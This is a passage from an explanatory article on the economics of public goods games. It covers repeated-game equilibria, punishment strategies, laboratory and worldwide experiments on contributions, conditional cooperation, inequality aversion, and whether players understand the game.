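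0.1 × 16T + 0.9 × (10T − 2) ≥ 10T + 8

which is true when at least 17 rounds remain. In a game of 100 rounds, there is therefore an equilibrium in which both contribute for at least the first 84.

The same method gives a much weaker guarantee for groups. In the four-player example, all three other players would have to be committed. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being committed, there is a one in a thousand chance that all three are. The calculation then guarantees contributions only until about 3,000 rounds remain. This is a worst case, and cooperation could last longer.

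### Choosing between equilibria

Contributing nothing in every round is also an equilibrium of the indefinite game, so the folk theorem does not predict cooperation. Ostrom (2009), in *Analyzing Collective Action*, wrote that these results led to "an explosion of the number of possible equilibria". Adding uncertainty about players' motives does not narrow the range of possible outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, in a long enough game, a tiny chance of the right kind of irrational behaviour can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

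Players therefore have to guess which equilibrium the others have in mind. Suppose each of the others either follows the grim trigger or never contributes. In the four-player example, contributing is worthwhile only if the chance that all three follow the grim trigger is at least (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is 0.5, a player has to be certain that all three will follow it. When δ is 0.9, the chance needs to be only 11 per cent, which means each of the three must be about 48 per cent likely to follow it. In a group of 100, with m still at 0.4 and δ at 0.9, each of the others would have to be about 94 per cent likely to follow it, even though the minimum δ in the table for a group of that size is only 0.015.

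### Punishment that hurts everyone

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members of a large group can't punish free riders by withdrawing their own contributions without harming themselves. This is true even in a group of four. If one player defects permanently, the other three would earn 24 each by continuing to contribute, but only 20 by stopping. In a group of 100 with m at 0.4, each remaining contributor would earn 792 a round by continuing, compared with 20 by stopping. If the contributors can talk after a defection, it is in their interest to agree to ignore it, and a free rider who foresees this has little reason to fear punishment.

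A group can instead restore cooperation after penalising only the defector. Suppose a defector in the four-player example must contribute all 20 tokens for one round while the others give nothing, after which everyone contributes again. The defector earns 8 in that round instead of 32. This loss of 24 is enough to deter a defection that gains 12 if δ is at least 0.5, the same minimum as before. A defector who refuses to contribute faces the same penalty in the next round, and gains nothing by delaying it if δ is at least 0.5. The other three each lose only 4, for one round, instead of the 12 they would lose in every round if everyone stopped contributing. Fines on individual free riders can also spare the contributors, although somebody has to bear the cost of imposing them.

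Taylor's analysis suggests another response, to tolerate some free-riding. Three of the four people can contribute, each on condition that the other two do, while the fourth never does. This is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.75. However, each of the four would rather be the free-rider, so they may struggle to agree on who contributes.

### Seeing who defected

When two people play, each can work out from the result what the other did. Ostrom notes that they can't do this with three or more players. If someone in the four-player game gives 20 tokens and the other three give 40 between them, one of the three may have given nothing, or all of them may have held something back.

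The grim trigger works without this information, but it ends cooperation after a single mistake. If each person accidentally fails to contribute in 1 per cent of rounds, the first lapse comes on average in about round 25 in a group of four, and in the first or second round in a group of 100. In *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, Wang and Zudenkova (2014) modelled a related problem, in which members may be temporarily limited in what they can contribute. In their model, the incentive to contribute doesn't simply rise or fall as the group grows.

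Players can respond to mistakes by being more patient. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, describe a two-person experiment in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, usually with a probability of one in eight. Tit for tat, or a more complex strategy that began by cooperating, fitted the behaviour of 47 per cent of players without these errors and 74 per cent with them. Most of the complex strategies waited for several apparent defections before punishing, or later returned to cooperation. But patience also lets a deliberate free rider defect more often before being punished, and a group that wants to punish only the culprit still needs a record of who did what.

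### Experiments on the chance of another round

Experimenters create an indefinite game by deciding at random after each round whether there will be another. In early experiments the probability of continuing had only a modest effect on cooperation, but participants usually played a single repeated game and had no chance to learn. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled later data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants who played several repeated games. The table gives their estimates of how many people would cooperate in the first round of a two-person prisoner's dilemma with one set of payoffs.

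| Chance of another round | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Cooperation was rare where the theory predicted it would be. By the seventh game, 14 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round where no equilibrium supported mutual cooperation, and 49 per cent did where one existed. Cooperation also depended on how risky it was. Where cooperating had the higher expected payoff for someone who thought their partner equally likely to follow the grim trigger or always defect, 56 per cent cooperated, compared with 16 per cent elsewhere.

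Playing against robots removes much of the doubt about what the other side will do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, when the chance of another round increased from 10 to 70 per cent, first-round cooperation with robot opponents rose from 9.5 to 76 per cent. The rise was steeper than in games between people, which supports the idea that uncertainty about partners often prevents cooperation.

Evidence from public goods games is weaker. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024) put 180 students into groups of four, with five tokens a round and m at 0.5. Some groups rolled a die after each round and stopped on a six, so the chance of another round was five in six, far above the minimum of one in three given by the formula. Others knew they would play exactly six or eleven rounds. Contributions were similar in the first three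 rounds. In the last three, they averaged 2.7 tokens with the die, 1.9 in the six-round game and 1.0 in the eleven-round game.

An uncertain ending therefore prevented the usual decline but did not bring groups close to full contributions. It is also unclear whether players kept contributing because they feared losing other people's contributions. Players with a known ending gave between 0.3 and 0.5 tokens more for each extra token in the others' previous average. When a die decided the ending, the estimate was 0.1 or less and not statistically different from zero, although it was too imprecise to rule out a moderate response.

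Anderson and colleagues compare their results with two earlier studies, neither of which found a significant overall difference between random and known endings. Tan and Wei used groups of five. *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017) used groups of two and four, and its groups of four contributed more when the ending was random.

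### Experiments in larger groups

In some experiments, people play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with each partner drawn at random from a larger group. In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium even if nobody knows who their partner is, because anyone who meets a defector starts defecting too, and the defection spreads until it reaches the person who started it.

Dal Bó and Fréchette report that the threat of spreading defection worked poorly in experiments by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, who used groups of six and 14 with a 90 per cent chance of another round. Cooperation in these groups soon fell to about the level expected in a single meeting, while fixed pairs kept cooperating. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari used more favourable payoffs and a 95 per cent chance of another round, and found that groups of four kept cooperating but a group of 14 cooperated less. The threat may not explain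 the small groups' cooperation, since about a third of the strategies people used in them were to cooperate unconditionally.

Camera and Casari also varied what people in groups of four could see of each other's choices. By the last game, cooperation was higher when players knew who had done what than when they saw everyone's choices without names. With names, 89 per cent of players cooperated in the second round if their new partner had cooperated with somebody else in the first, compared with 62 per cent if that partner had defected. When players met the same partner again, the figures were 96 and 40 per cent. A public record is easier to use in pairs than in a public goods game, because refusing to cooperate with one partner hurts only that partner, while withholding a contribution hurts the whole group.

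## How much people contribute in experiments

Theory predicts that rational egoists will contribute nothing in a linear public goods game when they know which round is the last. Experimenters have tested this prediction since the 1970s and found that people usually begin by contributing about half their money.

### A standard session

In a typical session, students sit at separate screens in a university computer room and read the rules. The computer sorts them at random into groups of, say, four, without telling anyone who else is in their group. Each student receives 20 tokens, and all four decide at the same time how many to put into the common account, where m might be 0.4. Each then sees the group's total and their own earnings, and the next round begins with 20 new tokens. After ten rounds, the experimenters exchange the tokens for cash and pay each student in private.

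In some experiments the same four people stay together throughout. In others the computer forms new groups after every round, so that players have less reason to build a reputation. In a third kind, each player makes only one decision. For *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) ran one-decision sessions that lasted about 20 minutes, in which British participants earned £5.20 on average, including a fixed £2. Before choosing, participants had to state correctly what a contributed token cost the giver and what it paid each group member.

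Ledyard (1993) describes a simpler version in *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments. Four students receive $5 each and put as much of it as they like into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four, so m is 0.5. Each student goes home with $5 if nobody gives anything and $10 if everybody gives everything. According to Ledyard, such a group can generally be expected to put in $8 to $12 of its $20, or 40 to 60 per cent. Some members give nothing, some give all $5 and others give part of it.

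That range is a rough guide. Ledyard counted at least twelve choices that an experimenter has to make even in this simple design, such as whether the students sit face to face and whether they learn the result. Each choice had significantly affected contributions in at least one experiment, but for most of them, other experiments had found no effect or the opposite one. Market experiments give much steadier results. If one trader sells too cheaply, another takes advantage and the price soon recovers, whereas an unexpectedly large or small contribution changes the whole group's earnings.

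### Marwell and Ames

Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, distinguished two versions of the free-rider hypothesis. The weak version predicts that groups will provide less of a public good than would be best for them, and the strong version predicts virtually none.

The researchers first checked that they had understood the theory by describing one of their games to six economists and a sociologist. One economist declined to answer. Of the six who answered, four thought that theory predicted no contributions at all, one put the figure below 5 per cent and one said 30 per cent. The experts' own forecasts of what people would actually contribute averaged about 20 per cent.

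In the basic experiment, 32 high-school students in Madison, Wisconsin, each received 225 tokens and were told they belonged to a group of 80. A token was worth one cent if kept, but if contributed it earned the group an average of 2.2 cents, which all 80 members shared equally. A student who contributed everything gave up $2.25 and could expect to get back about six cents. If all 80 did so, each would receive $4.95. On average, the students contributed 42 per cent of their tokens.

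Marwell and Ames then changed one feature after another:

| Version of the experiment | Average share of tokens given |
|---|---|
| Basic version, group of 80 | 42% |
| Some members have more tokens or a larger share of the benefit | 53% |
| The good is worth very little unless the group gives 8,000 tokens | 51% |
| Same threshold rule in groups of four: students who could gain by paying alone | 87% |
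| Same threshold rule in groups of four: all other students | 60% |
| Students who had played before, with payoffs doubled | 47% |
| Payoffs five times as high | 28–35% |

The strong version failed and the weak version held in every row. The 87 per cent figure also fits Olson's idea that a member who gains enough from a good will pay for it alone. Graduate students in economics were the exception that gave the paper its title. They contributed only about 20 per cent, either because economics attracts people who think like rational egoists or because studying it teaches them to.

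The students told an interviewer their decisions by telephone and explained their reasons, so some may have given more to look generous. About 40 per cent of the students Marwell and Ames approached declined to take part, although their backgrounds were similar to those of the students who agreed.

### Repeated rounds and higher returns

Economists soon moved the game into the laboratory and repeated it. Isaac and Walker varied both m and group size and found that the lower return, rather than group size, reduced contributions. Many later experiments confirmed that people give more when m is higher. Struwe and her colleagues report that large increases in m, comparable to a doubling from 0.4 to 0.8, had typically raised first-round contributions by 17 to 30 percentage points, although a rational egoist would give nothing at either return.

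Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, lists the patterns that experimenters had found most often. People give 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens in a single game or in the first round of a repeated one. Contributions fall in later rounds but stay well above zero. When players know that a round is the last, more than 70 per cent of them give nothing.

Each pattern has exceptions. In the groups of 100 that Isaac and his colleagues studied, nearly 40 per cent of players gave nothing in the last round, far below Ostrom's figure. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, gave players different returns, which changed at random after each round. They saw much more free-riding than usual, and contributions declined very little over time.

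In her 2003 meta-analysis of linear public goods experiments, Jennifer Zelmer found that people gave more when m was higher and when groups stayed together. They gave less when they had played before or when the experimenter first asked them to predict what others would give. Marwell and Ames had found that experienced students gave about as much as beginners, but their students had never seen the results of an earlier game, whereas players in repeated experiments usually have.

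### When people decide only once

Most of the evidence about m comes from games in which people make several decisions. Struwe and her colleagues tested whether it also matters when people decide only once. Their main study put 952 people into groups of four under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Tokens each | m | Each earns if nobody gives | Each earns if everybody gives everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
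| Low return | 100 | 0.4 | 100 | 160 |
| High return | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 320 |
| High return, fewer tokens | 50 | 0.8 | 50 | 160 |

Doubling m from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the giver's net loss on each contributed token from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises the other three members' combined gain from 1.2 to 2.4. Someone who values another person's token at a quarter of their own should therefore give nothing when m is 0.4 and everything when it is 0.8.

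People gave between 40 and 50 per cent of their tokens in all three conditions. With 100 tokens each, the higher return changed average contributions by −0.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). With 50 tokens each, contributions were 4.7 points higher than in the low-return condition (−0.9 to 10.3). Struwe and colleagues say they can exclude effects as small as eight points. That claim is slightly too strong for the second comparison, but both intervals lie well below the 17 to 30 points found in earlier work.

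Confusion is unlikely to explain the result. Only 2.8 per cent of participants said that they had not fully understood the task, and excluding them did not change the result. Participants who said afterwards that they had wanted to increase the group's earnings gave about 24 points more than those who did not, and those who said they mistrusted the others gave about 15 points less. The result was also the same whether participants were asked for predictions before or after they contributed.

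The same team had already seen this result in a more complicated game. Each group of eight had four people who could contribute and four who only benefited. In some conditions, the beneficiaries could send the contributors money or pay to raise m. Most beneficiaries paid to raise m when they could, and 62 of the 80 groups reached the maximum of 0.8. The contributors did not respond to the higher m. Across three comparisons, their average contributions changed by between −2.8 and 2.5 points, with margins of error of eight or nine points either way. Struwe and her colleagues had not expected this, and ran the simpler study to check it.

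The older finding still holds for repeated games, where many studies have replicated it, but it may not apply to a single decision, such as whether to give to an emergency appeal. One possible reason is that an early contribution in a repeated game may persuade others to give later, which is more worthwhile when m is higher, while a single decision has no later rounds to influence. The participants also expected the same contributions from others whether m was high or low, and those who expected more gave more.

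The absence of later rounds can't be the whole explanation, though. Struwe and her colleagues cite two studies of prisoner's dilemmas played only once, in which people cooperated much more when mutual cooperation paid better. They also cite an experiment in which a higher m raised single contributions after players had worked out how they would respond to each possible contribution by the others. People may respond to m only when something prompts them to think about it, such as a choice between two clear options or a series of hypothetical cases.

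### A choice put to 101,123 people

The largest experiment on cooperation so far used a different game. Falk, Boneva and colleagues (2026), in *Homo cooperans*, a paper in *Science*, added it to the Gallup World Poll, a survey of representative national samples, and collected decisions from 101,123 people in 125 countries. The survey paired each person with a stranger from the same country and offered them two options, which in the American version were:

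- take $100, with no donation
- take $70, and if the stranger also takes $70, a charity that fights global warming receives $400.

Worldwide, 69 per cent of people cooperated by choosing the $70. When asked how many out of 100 others in their country would do the same, they guessed 47 on average. The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others’ willingness to cooperate* (2026) reports that people guessed too low in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86 per cent cooperated and the average guess was below 48.

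*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same four economists on about half of the participants, reports national cooperation rates from 28 per cent in Egypt to between 91 and 92 per cent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. Since the donation requires both members of a pair to cooperate, these rates imply that only 8 per cent of pairs in Egypt would trigger it, compared with about 84 per cent in the most cooperative countries.

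The researchers tested whether pessimism discourages cooperation by telling a random half of the participants, before they chose, that most people in the world regard climate change as a serious problem. This raised their guesses and their willingness to cooperate. SAFE, the institute where one of the four researchers works, calls the increase in cooperation modest in *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good is high* (2026).

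The message did not tell people how many others had cooperated. It may have increased cooperation partly by making climate change seem more serious, not only by changing what people expected of their partner. *Who Cooperates?* (2017) tests the effect of expectations more directly. In that experiment, which also used representative samples, people contributed more to a public good when the researchers led them to expect more cooperation from others.

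### How the climate choice differs from a public goods game

In the linear public goods game, the players share the return, and all earn more if everyone contributes. In the climate game, two players earn $70 each if both cooperate and $100 each if both defect, so they are better off cooperating only if they care about the donation. A rational egoist defects in both games, but mutual defection leaves egoists worse off only in the public goods game.

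People who do care about the donation face a different problem from the one in the standard game. The donation is made only if both players take $70, so neither can get it by free-riding on the other. The game is therefore closer to a weakest-link good, where the danger is that the other person will not do their part. Suppose the donation is worth $60 to someone. Giving up $30 for it makes sense if their partner is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. This person would take the $100 if they believed the average guess of 47 per cent, and the $70 if they knew the true figure of 69 per cent. In a linear public goods game, expectations about others would not affect the choice of someone who cared only about the players' total earnings.

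The 69 per cent figure is also a share of people, while the 40 to 60 per cent in public goods games is a share of money. Someone who would have given a quarter of their tokens in a public goods game had to choose here between cooperating fully and not at all. In early tests, a version with more choices confused people in some countries.

People cooperated less in a game where the benefit went to their partner. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, by Romano and colleagues (2021), reports a prisoner's dilemma played online by 18,411 people. Average cooperation was 36 per cent in China, 45 per cent in Canada and 49 per cent in Bolivia. The higher rates in the climate game could be due to its good cause, its rule that both people had to cooperate, or differences in how the two studies recruited and paid participants.

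### Larger stakes

Participants in the climate game had little or no chance of receiving the sums they chose between. In 114 countries, they knew that the researchers would pick one country at random and carry out the decisions of one in ten participants there. Each decision had a one in 1,140 chance of being carried out, so choosing $70 over $100 cost less than three cents on average. In the other 11 countries, the choice was hypothetical. People may still have answered as though the money were real, but we can't tell from the experiment how many would give up a guaranteed $30.

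Marwell and Ames tested the effect of higher payoffs more directly by repeating their basic experiment with payoffs five times as high. Contributions fell from 42 per cent to between 28 and 35 per cent. The estimate is uncertain because results differed between interviewers, which happened nowhere else in their research, and the more experienced interviewers recorded the higher figure. A student who gave 70 tokens still gave up a guaranteed $3.50, mostly for the benefit of strangers.

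Ostrom concluded that larger payoffs don't change the broad pattern, but she relied mostly on ultimatum games, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. When Lisa Cameron ran the game in Indonesia for stakes of up to three months' wages, 56 per cent of proposers still offered between 40 and 50 per cent of the money. But a selfish proposer might also make a generous offer, for fear that the other person would reject a low one. The Honduran villagers who played ten rounds of the linear game are better evidence. They stood to earn about two to six days' income and still gave around half of their money in each round.

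### Students and other people

Andre and his colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 1,500 studies of cooperation. Of those studies, 85 per cent used student samples and 80 per cent used Western ones. Students may be unusual in their age, income or familiarity with experiments.

When people contribute only once, it seems to matter little whether they are students or members of the public, or whether they take part online or in a laboratory. Struwe and her colleagues found that members of the British public contributed almost exactly the same share as Austrian students in a laboratory. The difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six. Students who took part online gave slightly less than those in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the students and the public were from different countries, a national difference could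 have hidden an effect of being a student.

Culture appears to matter more. National rates in the climate game ranged from 28 to 92 per cent, and their standard deviation was about four times what chance alone would produce. But the meta-analysis that Andre and colleagues cite found no significant differences between societies, and its national estimates are unrelated to theirs. Andre and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the meta-analysis combined experiments with different rules, whereas they used the same game everywhere. Their figures do correlate with those of Romano and colleagues, who also used one game throughout.

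### Whether giving in experiments predicts giving elsewhere

People may give more or less in the laboratory than in ordinary life. Participants could be more generous because they receive money they did not earn and know that researchers will examine what they do with it. But they could also be less generous, since they don't know the people they are helping and nobody they know will find out if they give nothing. These experiments therefore don't show that people will pay 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a real public good.

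The experiments could still identify which people or societies are more cooperative. Andre and his colleagues found that a country whose cooperation rate in the climate game was one standard deviation higher had about ten more blood donations per 1,000 people, and about nine percentage points more of its population was fully vaccinated against Covid-19. But cooperative countries were also richer (the correlation between cooperation and the logarithm of income per person was 0.62), and rich countries can more easily afford vaccines and blood services. Comparing countries also doesn't establish that the people who cooperated in the game were the ones who gave blood.

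Devesh Rustagi and colleagues asked members of Ethiopian groups that manage shared forests to play a two-person public goods game, and found that groups with more conditional cooperators had forests in better condition. The result links behaviour in the game to the upkeep of a real shared resource, although belonging to a well-run group may also have made people more willing to cooperate.

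## Why people contribute, and why contributions fall

In a typical ten-round game, people first contribute about half of their tokens and give less as the game goes on. One explanation is that most people are willing to contribute if others do, and cut back when others give less than they hoped. Another is that many players don't realise at first that contributing costs them money, and learn this as they play. Both explanations predict falling contributions, so researchers have had to design experiments to distinguish between them.

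### Asking people how they would respond to others

Someone who gives 8 tokens in an ordinary public goods game might give 8 whatever the others did, or might be matching what they expect from the others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a way to tell these people apart. They put 44 Zurich students into groups of four, with 20 tokens each and m at 0.4. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating what they would give if the other three gave each whole-number average from 0 to 20 tokens.

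A four-sided die picked one member of each group, whose contribution was then set by their table. The other three gave their ordinary contributions, so either answer could determine what a student gave. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the fourth gave whatever their table listed for an average of 6. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by encouraging others to give later, and a rational egoist would have filled the table with zeros.

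Half of the students, 22 in all, gave more when others gave more. Only four of these conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and only 12 per cent of their contributions were above the others' average. Thirteen students gave nothing, however much the others gave. Six followed a hump-shaped pattern, roughly matching the others up to about 10 tokens and then giving less as the others gave more.

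In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found much the same pattern. They tightened the definitions of the types, so the columns below are not strictly comparable.

| Type | 2001 experiment | 17 replications |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 50% | 61% |
| Free riders | 30% | 19% |
| Hump-shaped | 14% | 10% |
| Same positive amount whatever others give | 2% | 4% |
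| Other | 5% | 6% |

Most of these experiments took place in rich countries, and the pattern may not hold everywhere. Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit (2025), in *Are Poor People Conditionally Cooperative?*, gave 1,248 households in rural Mozambique 100 meticais each, worth about $1.55. They asked how much each would donate to a new school-meals programme if between zero and seven of the other households surveyed in the community donated. By Thöni and Volk's definitions, only 16 per cent were conditional cooperators and fewer than 1 per cent were free riders. The largest group, 30 per cent, gave less when more households donated.

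The method may explain part of the difference. An interviewer asked the questions aloud, and households responded to the number of donors, not to how much those donors gave. The good was also different. The programme needed donations only for small purchases such as soap, so a household could reasonably give less if others were already covering the cost. In the linear game, an extra token is equally useful however much others have given.

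### How matching makes contributions fall

A group can lose most of its contributions even if only one member wants to free-ride. Suppose three people each give whatever the group's average was in the previous round, and a fourth always gives nothing. The three begin with 12 tokens each. The group's total is 36 and its average is 9, so each of the three gives 9 in the second round. The average is then 6.75, and they give that in the third. They lose a quarter of their contributions every round:

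contribution in round t = 12 × 0.75^(t−1)

By round ten, each matcher gives less than one token. If a fourth matcher replaced the free rider, all four would keep giving 12. *Conditional Cooperation* (Gachter, 2007) therefore lists grouping cooperators together as one possible remedy for fragile cooperation.

Contributions also fall without any free riders if people only partly match what others gave. If all four members start by giving 12 tokens and then each give 80 per cent of the previous round's average, each gives 1.6 tokens in round ten.

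Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, investigated how much each cause matters. Their 140 students filled in the table and also played ten rounds of the ordinary game, with new groups each round. In every round they guessed what the others would give, and earned a little extra for accurate guesses. Each guess was roughly a weighted average of the student's previous guess (57 per cent) and what the others had just given (42 per cent).

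The researchers then simulated the game. When the simulated players gave exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed at their starting level of about 8 tokens. When the players also followed the students' tables, contributions fell much as they had in the real sessions. Giving every player the same average table made little difference until the last few rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that partial matching causes the decline and that free riders only speed it up.

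The average table was approximately

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average

If four people followed this rule and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, their contributions would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, then 2.8, and level off at about 1.7. The real decline was slower because students changed their expectations gradually and gave more than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds. The average includes the free riders' zeros, but the slope would still be only about 0.55 without them, so the conclusion holds. The close fit between simulation and data is weaker evidence, because the researchers estimated the simulation's weights from the same sessions.

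### Preferences and expectations in four countries

Two people who are equally willing to match others' contributions will give different amounts if they expect different contributions from others. If both give half of what they expect others to give, one who expects 12 tokens gives 6 and one who expects 6 gives 3.

Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, used the table method to separate preferences from expectations among 360 students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. Each student played once, with 20 tokens and m set at 0.4, and guessed what the others would give. The Moroccan and Turkish students contributed less than the American and British ones. Conditional cooperators were the largest type in all four countries, and their share did not differ significantly between countries.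 The main difference was that the American and British students expected more from others.

Preferences varied a little between countries. American and British students gave about 0.44 tokens more for each extra token in the others' average contribution, while Moroccan and Turkish students raised theirs by less. The share of free riders also differed.

The players were anonymous and never met again, so Weber and colleagues suggest that the players' expectations came from everyday life. In the World Values Survey, 5 per cent of people in Britain and 6 per cent in the United States believed that most people were trying to take advantage of them, compared with 14 per cent in Turkey and 20 per cent in Morocco. But a student who had already decided to give little might have guessed that others would give little too, to justify the decision. *Who Cooperates?* provides better evidence that expectations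 affect contributions, because it deliberately raised some people's expectations and found that they then gave more.

### People who cut back when others give a lot

Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, found that people with hump-shaped tables can help cooperation survive when a good has a threshold, even though they exploit generous groups.

In one model, each person follows one of four strategies: give everything, give nothing, match the others, or match the others up to half of their own endowment and give less beyond that. People play in groups until their contributions settle down, and the strategies that earn more become more common in the next generation. In the simplest case, the public good produces nothing unless the group gives more than half of its total endowment.

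Suppose four people have 20 tokens each, and each receives another 32 if the group gives more than 40 in total. If all four follow the hump-shaped strategy and expect 8 tokens from each other, each gives 8. The total of 32 is too low, and they are left with 12 tokens each. Now suppose one of them gives all 20 instead. The other three still settle on 8, because for each of them the other members' average contribution is (20 + 8 + 8)/3 = 12, and someone following the hump-shaped strategy gives 8 when the average is 12. The total is now 44, so the group gets the good. The member who gave 20 ends up with 32 tokens, which is less than the others' 44 but much more than the 12 each had when all four gave 8.

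One generous person always pushes a group over the threshold in this way if the other members follow the hump-shaped strategy, but achieves nothing if the others never contribute. Generous people can therefore spread through a population of hump-shaped contributors, and the two types together can keep out people who never contribute.

In simulations of groups of 12 with a fairly sharp threshold, about 56 per cent of people ended up following the hump-shaped strategy and 23 per cent gave everything. Overall, people contributed about 56 per cent of their endowments. Without the hump-shaped strategy, people who gave nothing came to dominate groups of nine or more. In groups of four, nearly everyone matched the others. In groups of 16, cooperation fell to about 5 per cent even with the hump-shaped strategy available.

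The model requires people to start cutting back their contributions at or above the good's threshold. People who start below it can make cooperation worse. The model also predicts populations very different from those in experiments, where about 10 per cent of people have hump-shaped contribution tables and 4 per cent give a fixed positive amount. Most of those experiments used linear games, so they don't test the prediction directly.

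### Dislike of unequal earnings

Altruism and warm glow can explain why people contribute, but not why they match each other's contributions. In the linear game, a token does the same good however much others give. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that the usual versions of both theories therefore predict that a person's contribution doesn't depend on what others do.

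Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike earning less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike earning more. In a group of n people, someone who earns xᵢ has utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The sums cover the other n − 1 people. The first adds up how far the person is behind those who earn more, and the second how far they are ahead of those who earn less. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α ≥ β and 0 ≤ β < 1. They kept β below 1 because nobody would throw money away just to avoid being ahead. A rational egoist has α = β = 0.

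In the linear game, everyone receives the same amount from the common account, so people's earnings differ only by the tokens they keep. Suppose all the others give 10 tokens, and one player considers giving 9 instead of 10. Keeping the extra token earns that player 1 − m. It also puts them one token ahead of everyone else, which costs them β. They give the tenth token if β is at least 1 − m, or

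m + β ≥ 1

When m is 0.4, β has to be at least 0.6. Nobody gives an eleventh token, because it would cost them 1 − m and put them behind everyone else. People who meet the condition therefore match the others' contributions, and people who don't meet it give nothing.

If all four players meet the condition, any equal contribution is an equilibrium, including zero. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a coordination game, in which the players' expectations of one another determine how much the group gives.

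One free rider is enough to destroy this cooperation when m is 0.4. Suppose three people give 10 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing. A contributor who keeps one more token gains 0.6. Getting ahead of the other two contributors lowers their utility by 2β/3, but narrowing the gap with the free rider raises it by α/3. Because α is at least as large as β, the net loss from inequality is at most β/3, which is less than 0.34. The contributor therefore cuts back, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing. If m were 0.8, a contributor would gain only 0.2 by keeping the token, and three people with α and β both at 0.7 could go on contributing despite the free rider.

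The model explains why people might match others and why one free rider can do so much damage, but it fits some of the evidence badly. Few conditional cooperators match others exactly, and most give a little less. The model also predicts that raising m from 0.4 to 0.8 will lead everyone whose β is between 0.2 and 0.6 to contribute, if they expect others to give something. Struwe and colleagues found no such increase when people played only once, even though participants expected others to contribute substantially. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, concluded that conditional cooperation fits a wish to follow a social norm better than it fits inequality aversion, warm glow or confusion.

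### Whether players understand the game

A player who misunderstands the game may contribute without wanting to help anyone. Andreoni tested for this in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments: Kindness or Confusion?* (1995). He paid some players from a fixed pot according to how their earnings ranked within the group. Under this rule, contributing lowers a player's rank and can't make the group richer, so people who still contribute are probably confused. By comparing these players with players in the ordinary game, he estimated that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood that they could earn more by free-riding but cooperated anyway.

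Andreoni attributed the decline in contributions mainly to "frustrated attempts at kindness". In an earlier experiment, he had told players at the end of a game that they would play again, and contributions rose. People who had simply learned that contributing doesn't pay would have had no reason to start again.

Maxwell Burton-Chellew, a behavioural scientist, has argued that confusion plays a much larger role. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) had 616 participants in Lausanne play one round with three computers that chose at random. The participants knew that their contributions would help nobody, but 82 per cent contributed, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of their tokens. When they then played with people, their average contribution began at about 47 per cent.

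The main experiment varied what players learned after each of nine rounds with the same three people:

| What players saw | Average fall in contributions per round |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 percentage points |
| Other members' contributions, or the group's average | 1.9 |
| Their own earnings | 3.6 |
| Both contributions and earnings | 3.4 |

Contributions fell 1.5 points a round faster when players saw their earnings as well as contributions than when they saw only contributions. Someone who understands the game can work out their earnings from the contributions, so being shown them should make no difference. Burton-Chellew and Guérin concluded that players were learning from their earnings how to make more money. Contributions also fell when people played with computers, from 41 per cent before the nine rounds to between 27 and 35 per cent afterwards, and fell most among players who had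 seen their earnings.

This is strong evidence that learning speeds up the decline, but the evidence that people hardly respond to each other is weaker. Contributions fell almost twice as fast when players saw what others gave as when they saw nothing. That difference was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups played without any information, and the true effect could be as large as 2.2 points a round. Seeing their own low earnings may also have made conditional cooperators more aware that others were taking advantage of them.

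Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked players about their motives. Of the 568 who answered, 54 per cent said they had mainly wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 28 per cent to avoid unequal outcomes, 12 per cent to help the group and 6 per cent to earn more than others. People may be reluctant to admit selfishness, so the 54 per cent figure could be too low. However, players answered after the game, when some may have become more selfish because others had given little.

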